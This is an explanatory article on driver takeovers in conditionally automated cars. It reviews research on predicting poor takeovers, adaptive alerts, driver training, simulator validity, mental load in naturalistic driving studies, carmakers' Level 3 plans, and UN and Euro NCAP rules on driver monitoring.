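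A car that checks the driver continuously has more chances to be wrong. At 80% specificity, checking a capable driver once a minute would produce about 12 false alarms an hour. The car could wait for several alarms in a row before acting, but it would then be slower to respond to a real problem.

Whether one correct alarm in six is good enough depends on what the car does next. Making a beep slightly louder for five drivers who don't need it does little harm, but stopping on a motorway for five who could have taken over might cause a crash.

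### What could a car do with a forecast?

The most obvious response to a predicted poor takeover is to request the takeover earlier. Takeover times vary too much for one time budget to suit every driver. Liang and colleagues cite a range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across 520 takeovers. But they warn that drivers may treat a request that comes much too early as a false alarm and become less vigilant.

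To request a takeover earlier, the car must also predict the driver's performance earlier. If it might issue the request five seconds before the usual moment, it can't base that decision on data from those last five seconds. The 2023 model was 90% accurate with its 1–3 second window and 87% accurate with its 7–10 second window. If the windows are measured in seconds before the request, predicting earlier reduces accuracy only slightly.

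The range of the car's sensors also limits how early it can warn the driver. Du and colleagues issued some takeover requests 100 metres before the hazard because that was the range of a typical laser sensor. A car can give earlier warning only of things recorded in advance, such as a motorway exit or roadworks on its map.

When the car cannot request a takeover earlier, it can slow down before any hazard appears. With 100 metres of warning at 100 km/h, the time budget is 3.6 seconds, and a driver who starts braking after two seconds must brake at 8.7 m/s² to stop in time. At 80 km/h, the budget is 4.5 seconds and the same driver needs only 4.4 m/s². Slowing by 20 km/h roughly halves the braking required, and it helps even if the forecast about the driver was wrong. The drawbacks are a slower journey and perhaps some impatient drivers behind.

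A car could also limit what the driver does. Pakdamanian and colleagues suggest letting drivers continue a task while the car predicts a good takeover, and warning them to do less of it when the prediction worsens. This fits the evidence that tasks occupying the eyes and hands harm takeovers more than mental load does. However, a car can detect that a driver is holding a tablet without measuring their heart rate.

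The car could also change its alert when it predicts a poor takeover. Du and colleagues propose adding visual or other signals to convey urgency and direct the driver's attention. But if stress after the request impairs driving, a more alarming alert could make the takeover worse. Showing the driver where the hazard is may then be safer than sounding a harsher alarm.

In *From prediction to prevention*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2026) modelled the takeovers of 44 drivers on simulated expressway ramps, using eye-tracking measures of workload, driving style and risk. Their model predicted risky interactions, such as another car cutting in, up to 0.78 seconds ahead. A driver looking at a tablet needs about a second just to look up, so these predictions would be more useful for automatic braking than for a takeover request. Aggressive drivers in the study responded faster but then drove less steadily,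 so predicting takeover time alone is not enough.

### Have adaptive requests worked?

Researchers have proposed adaptive takeover requests more often than they have tested them. Azimi and colleagues cite one study in which alerts that adapted to the driver's cognitive state improved takeovers. Gomaa, Engel and colleagues ran two simulator experiments on how a car should adapt (*Your Interface, Your Control*, 2025). In one, 37 people had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over. In the other, 29 people saw the request either on the windscreen or on a screen beside the steering wheel. Before the request, participants were typing or searching for something on a tablet while the simulated car drove in town or in the country.

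Gomaa and colleagues recommend longer time budgets and windscreen alerts for non-hazardous events in complex surroundings. For hazardous events in simple surroundings, they recommend shorter budgets and alerts on the lower screen. They based this on comparisons of fixed settings and did not test a car that switches between them. The recommendations also depend largely on the road and the event, which a car could often identify without monitoring the driver's state.

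A convincing trial would randomly assign drivers to a car that adapts to their state, a car that adapts only to the road and the task, and a car with a fixed but generous time budget. The fixed budget matters because giving everyone a longer warning requires no prediction, so it can't miss the drivers who need more time. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, cite a 2018 experiment by Wan and Wu in which drivers took over best with budgets of 10 to 60 seconds. If most takeover requests can come that early, an adaptive system may have little left to improve.

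### Training drivers instead

In their own experiment, Wang and colleagues tried to improve drivers through training, which also avoids the need to predict a poor takeover. They divided 48 new drivers into three groups of 16. The first group learned only how to operate the automation. The second also learned about its limits, the effects of distraction and the driver's responsibilities. The third learned all of this and rehearsed a takeover four times, with feedback each time. They practised putting down the task and scanning the road, then taking control, then continuing to watch the traffic while choosing a manoeuvre.

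Each driver then took over control four times, at roadworks or in fog, with time budgets of six or ten seconds, while doing arithmetic or a 1-back task on a screen. The table compares each kind of fuller training with the basic instructions.

| Measure | Knowledge and responsibility | Knowledge, responsibility and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 0.85 s shorter | 0.82 s shorter |
| Average distance from the centre of the lane | No significant difference | 0.11 m smaller |
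| Rise in heart rate | No significant difference | 0.7 beats a minute smaller |
| Self-rated workload (0–20) | No significant difference | 2.4 points lower |
| Hardest braking | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Drivers who practised were no faster than those who only had the lessons, but they held a steadier position and their heart rates rose less. This fits Agrawal and Peeta's finding that a larger rise in heart rate went with a worse takeover. But practice could have caused both the steadier steering and the smaller rise, so the result doesn't show that staying calmer improved the steering. The difference in heart rate was also tiny compared with the differences between people, and only just significant (p = 0.04).

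The lane result also needs careful interpretation, because drivers had to change lanes at the roadworks. Wang and colleagues did not report collisions or minimum time to collision, so the experiment cannot show whether the training prevents crashes.

Part of the benefit may have come from drivers doing less of the other task. Before the request, the drivers who had practised spent 13 percentage points more of their time looking at the road than those with basic instructions, and they completed fewer sums. That is probably safer, but it leaves drivers with less of the freedom that Level 3 is supposed to provide. The drivers who practised had also done four more takeovers in the simulator than the other groups, so some of the improvement may be familiarity with the equipment. The researchers tested everyone straight after training, whereas an owner might not face a takeover until months later.

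## Do the simulator findings hold on real roads?

Some simulator findings should carry over to real roads. For example, how hard a driver must brake after starting late depends only on speed and distance. Studies of everyday driving also confirm that looking away from the road is dangerous. But they typically find no extra crashes from purely mental load, even though it impairs drivers in many experiments. University of Utah researchers measured workload and arousal in on-road studies of partly automated cars, but not how well drivers took over.

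### What a simulator leaves out

Because nobody gets hurt in a simulated crash, a takeover request may frighten drivers less than it would on a real motorway, and drivers may be more willing to risk a tight lane change. If stress impairs takeovers, simulator studies could understate the harm because simulators produce less stress.

Simulator drivers also know that a request is coming. In the Department for Transport's experiment, each person did eight drives, and the request came after two to four minutes of automation every time. The owner of a car with a traffic-jam system would get a routine request whenever the jam cleared, but might go months without an urgent one. Frequent requests keep simulator drivers ready, and short drives leave them little time to get drowsy. Both probably make their takeovers look better than an owner's would. But an owner has had months to learn how the car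 behaves, while most participants are using an unfamiliar system.

A simulator has absolute validity if it gives the same numbers as a real road, and relative validity if it puts conditions in the same order. A simulator with only relative validity might correctly show that holding a tablet delays drivers more than talking does, but get the length of the delays wrong. Relative validity is enough for comparing tasks, but choosing a safe time budget requires absolute validity.

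Even two simulators can give different results. The department ran its experiment at University College London and Loughborough University, and the London participants generally took longer to reach the right speed after taking over. They took control with the wheel or pedals, while participants at Loughborough said "Ready to drive" and a researcher gave them control. The difference between sites was not conclusive, but the equipment or the procedure could have caused it.

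### 71 drivers in four production cars

*No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands* (Lohani, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) compared manual driving with partial automation on two interstate highways in Utah. The 71 drivers, aged 21 to 64, had never used partial automation. The cars were a Cadillac, a Nissan, a Tesla and a Volvo. Drivers kept their hands on the wheel and watched the road for about 20 minutes at a time, with a researcher beside them.

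Heart rate, RMSSD and response speed on the detection task did not differ significantly between manual and automated driving. Because a non-significant result can simply mean too little data, the researchers also calculated Bayes factors:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is no difference ÷ probability of the data if there is a difference

By convention, a Bayes factor above 100 is extreme evidence for no difference, and the researchers reported extreme evidence on all three measures. The Bayes factor depends on the size of the difference expected under the alternative hypothesis, so it can favour "no difference" when there is a small difference.

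The heart measures have another weakness. The researchers subtracted each driver's readings in the first two minutes of a drive from the readings in the remaining 18. If the automation was already on in those two minutes, the subtraction would have cancelled any effect the automation had from the start.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation* (2020) evidently describes the same 71 drivers but reports a different result. With the automation on, they responded more slowly to the detection task, missed more of its signals and had weaker alpha waves. The foundation, which commissioned the research, concludes that they were paying more attention to the road and had less left for the task. Drowsiness is a less likely explanation, because it would probably have made the alpha waves stronger.

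The difference was probably small. In the later paper, drivers responded to 96% of the signals when driving manually and 95% when using automation. Neither analysis suggests that partial automation left these new users with too little to do.

Drivers also said they felt more nervous with the automation on, although Lohani and colleagues found no difference in heart rate. The nervousness may have been too mild to affect it. But the result also fits the meta-analysis in which stress barely raised heart rate during autonomous driving. This is another reason to doubt that a normal heart rate before a takeover request means the driver is calm.

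The researchers removed every stretch of driving in which the driver had to deal with an event, such as debris, roadworks or an emergency vehicle. This made the comparison between manual and automated driving fairer, but it excluded the moments most like a takeover.

### Several weeks with the same car

In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (2023), Strayer, Cooper and colleagues tested drivers before and after they commuted in a partly automated car for six to eight weeks. At the first test, results from a detection task suggested that drivers paid more attention to the road with automation than without it. At the second, the task results suggested that their attention during automated driving had fallen significantly on the easier of two highways, but EEG recordings showed no such fall.

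Cameras recorded the commutes in between. Drivers used the automation more than 70% of the time, but less when the driving was demanding. The car issued more warnings as drivers gained experience, which the researchers interpret as a sign of more relaxed supervision. Drivers also did other tasks more often as the weeks passed. This increase did not clearly differ between automated and manual driving, so drivers may simply have become used to the car or the cameras.

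In surveys, drivers said the automation made driving less stressful and that this benefit grew over time. They also became more comfortable letting their minds wander. New users may therefore be more tense but also more attentive than experienced users. Stapel and colleagues (2019), whom Lohani and colleagues cite, similarly found that automation lowered the workload of experienced users but made no difference to that of inexperienced ones.

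Simulator experiments mostly test people who are new to the system, so their results on stress may apply best to an owner's first few weeks with the car. The problem of having too little to do may appear only later.

### From partial to conditional automation

Findings from partial automation are only a rough guide to Level 3, where drivers may look away from the road but get a request when they have to take over. The Utah drivers were not allowed to use their phones in the 2020 study, so it could not test the tasks that impair takeovers most in simulators.

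The Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reviewed 59 studies of Level 2 systems. Drivers tended to be less attentive and less aware of the situation than when driving manually, but the evidence on workload was mixed. The review warns policymakers not to rely too heavily on this research even for newer supervised systems, which can start manoeuvres such as lane changes by themselves. The research is an even less reliable guide to Level 3 systems.

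In one of the studies in Nilsson's thesis, drivers were able to engage in a non-driving task while the car drove itself on public roads, so simulator studies are realistic in assuming that people will turn their attention to something else. But this does not show how well those drivers would take over. Researchers could test that on a closed track by giving each driver one unexpected takeover request and a soft dummy car to avoid, after either a mental task or no task. The event would feel more dangerous than one on a screen, though drivers would still expect something to happen.

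### Does mental load cause crashes in everyday driving?

Naturalistic studies use cameras and sensors to record people's ordinary journeys. They provide little evidence so far about Level 3 takeovers, but researchers can use them to check experimental findings about mental load in manual driving.

Results from experiments and naturalistic studies conflict. According to Nilsson, many experiments have found that phone conversations and memory tasks slow drivers' responses and make them worse at spotting hazards. But naturalistic studies by Klauer and colleagues (2006) and Fitch and colleagues (2013) found no higher risk of crashes or near-crashes during activities such as phone conversations, and three others, by Olson and colleagues (2009), Hickman and colleagues (2010) and Victor and colleagues (2015), found a lower risk.

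Both experiments and naturalistic studies find that looking away from the road is dangerous, so their disagreement elsewhere is not a general failure of experiments. It has several possible explanations.

Olson and colleagues suggest that talking keeps drivers alert, while Victor and colleagues suggest that it keeps them from doing something worse, such as texting. If the second explanation is right, talking could appear safe because some of the drivers who are not talking are looking at a phone.

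Drivers may also compensate. They can slow down or leave a bigger gap while they talk, and they can choose to talk when the road is quiet. A made-up example shows how much that choice could matter. Suppose that talking raises the risk of a near-crash by half on every road, but that drivers do most of their talking on quiet ones:

| | Quiet roads | Busy roads | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of talking time | 80% | 20% | 100% |
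| Share of other driving time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Near-crashes per 1,000 hours, not talking | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Near-crashes per 1,000 hours, talking | 1.5 | 6 | 2.4 |

When data from all roads are combined, talking looks slightly safer than not talking. A researcher who compared drivers on the same kind of road would find that talking is harmful, but only if the records were detailed enough to tell the kinds of road apart.

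Cameras also can't measure how hard drivers are thinking. Many phone calls take little thought, whereas a 2-back task is demanding throughout. A driver silently worrying about work counts as undistracted. Both problems would make mental load look less harmful than it is.

The last explanation is that experiments and everyday driving require different skills. Under the cognitive control hypothesis of Engström and colleagues (2017), mental load impairs actions that need deliberate thought but not well-practised, automatic ones. This would explain why mental tasks did not delay braking in Nilsson's simulator research. Drivers under mental load also looked away from the path ahead less often. If many real crashes happen because a driver was looking elsewhere when the car in front braked, mental load might do little harm or even help.

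### Which explanations apply to takeovers?

Talking could do more to keep drivers alert in an automated car than in a manually driven one, because they have less to do. It could also still replace a worse distraction, since a Level 3 driver on the phone is probably not reading.

Compensating is much harder in an automated vehicle, because the car sets the speed and following distance until the driver takes over. Drivers also can't save their conversations for easy moments if they don't know when the takeover request will come. If compensation is what protects drivers who talk during manual driving, mental load could be more dangerous in a takeover than the naturalistic studies suggest.

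Similarly, the cognitive control hypothesis implies that the small effects of mental load on simulator participants who had practised takeovers could underestimate the effects on owners of automated vehicles. Drivers brake so often that it becomes automatic, but an urgent takeover is rare and unfamiliar, so it needs more thought.

All of this is extrapolated from manual driving. It is a reason not to treat the naturalistic results as proof that mental load is safe in a Level 3 car, but it does not show that the load is dangerous there.

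### What carmakers are selling

In early 2026, heise online's *Autonomous Driving* named BMW and Mercedes-Benz as the only carmakers offering Level 3, but both have since paused it. BMW had charged €6,000 for its system. The supervised package on its new iX3, which allows hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h, costs €1,450, according to electrive. In March, BMW's research chief said demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable (S&P Global, 2026). Stellantis had shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025.

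Mercedes is making the same change. Its new hands-free system works on motorways at up to 130 km/h and is due in Germany at the end of 2026, but drivers must always be ready to take over (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*). WardsAuto reports that the company is still developing a future version of its Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h).

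China's industry is more committed to Level 3. An official of SAE-China, the country's society of automotive engineers, called it the necessary route to selling self-driving passenger cars on a large scale, according to Gasgoo's *L3 is essential for mass commercialization of autonomous driving in passenger vehicles* (2026). A mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers the driving itself, the user interface and remote assistance, among other things, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026).

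After the German withdrawal, research on mental load and on takeovers without a request matters most to European drivers. In a supervised car, they may talk or think about other things but must keep watching the road, so the main load they are allowed is purely mental. They may also have to take over because the automation has missed a hazard without warning them, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

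Speed makes a difference too. Most simulator drivers took over at motorway speeds, whereas BMW's Level 3 system only worked up to 60 km/h. A driver who has seven seconds to stop and starts braking after four must decelerate at 4.6 m/s² from 100 km/h, but only 2.8 m/s² from 60 km/h. A delay that is serious in an experiment might therefore have mattered little in the BMW, though it would matter more in the faster system that Mercedes is developing.

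### The ten-second rule

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. Under UNECE's text, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins to stop. People often describe this minimum as a deadline for the driver. The Department for Transport treats it as one, and was concerned that some of its participants took longer.

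For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds. It should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s² while stopping. For a car that holds its speed v until then, the shortest time budget is:

time budget (s) = 10 + v ÷ (2 × 4)

In a planned takeover, the driver would have about 12 seconds at 60 km/h and 14.5 seconds at 130 km/h. At the higher speed, the car would need to issue the request more than 500 metres ahead. Both times are much longer than the four to seven seconds in many simulator experiments, so a half-second delay from mental load should rarely matter.

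No such minimum applies to unplanned events, which include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling off a lorry. The car must issue the takeover request as soon as it detects the problem, and the driver may have little time. Experiments with short time budgets resemble these unplanned events.

Even then, if the driver has not responded, the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre once avoiding a collision would take braking of at least 5 m/s². A car approaching a stationary obstacle at 100 km/h reaches that point 2.8 seconds before impact. If the takeover request came seven seconds before impact, the car would brake or swerve 4.2 seconds after the request unless the driver had already taken over. Once the driver has taken over, the lane-keeping system no longer has this duty, though any separate emergency braking system must stay on. A driver who takes over quickly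 but handles the car badly could therefore be in more danger than one who does nothing.

### What cars have to monitor

Under Regulation 157, a car that can't confirm that the driver is available must warn the driver at once, and must issue a takeover request if the warning lasts 15 seconds. But its checks use signs such as blinking, head movements and gaze direction, and do not measure workload or stress. A driver absorbed in mental arithmetic while facing forwards could pass them all.

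In June 2026, a UN forum approved regulations requiring automated driving systems in general to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One part, draft UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. A notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026).

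The new rules require a car to verify that the user is ready before it hands over control, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. A proposed correction to the draft refers to gaze directed at the area relevant to driving (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026), so the car is likely to judge readiness at least partly from where the user is looking, though readiness could also include mental state.

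Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, asked carmakers in its 2022 guidance whether their monitoring detected cognitive distraction, but marked the question "for information" (Euro NCAP, 2022). Its draft protocol (Euro NCAP, 2024) describes distraction by how drivers look away. Drivers turn their heads in "owl" movements and mainly shift their eyes in "lizard" movements. The protocol also describes a high-sensitivity mode in which safety systems warn or intervene earlier to compensate for the driver's state. A car could also use this mode for an overloaded driver, if it could detect the overload.

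A 2025 international specification on driver readiness covers only partial automation. It divides readiness into availability, engagement in driving and intention to intervene, and sets no technical requirements for monitoring, according to iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management*.

The EU requires new cars to warn drowsy drivers. TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring* explains that many of these systems rely mainly on how the driver turns the steering wheel. The EU regulation, published on EUR-Lex, also describes them as inferring drowsiness indirectly from driving or steering patterns. This method works only while the driver is steering, so a Level 3 car that is driving itself would need a camera to detect drowsiness instead.
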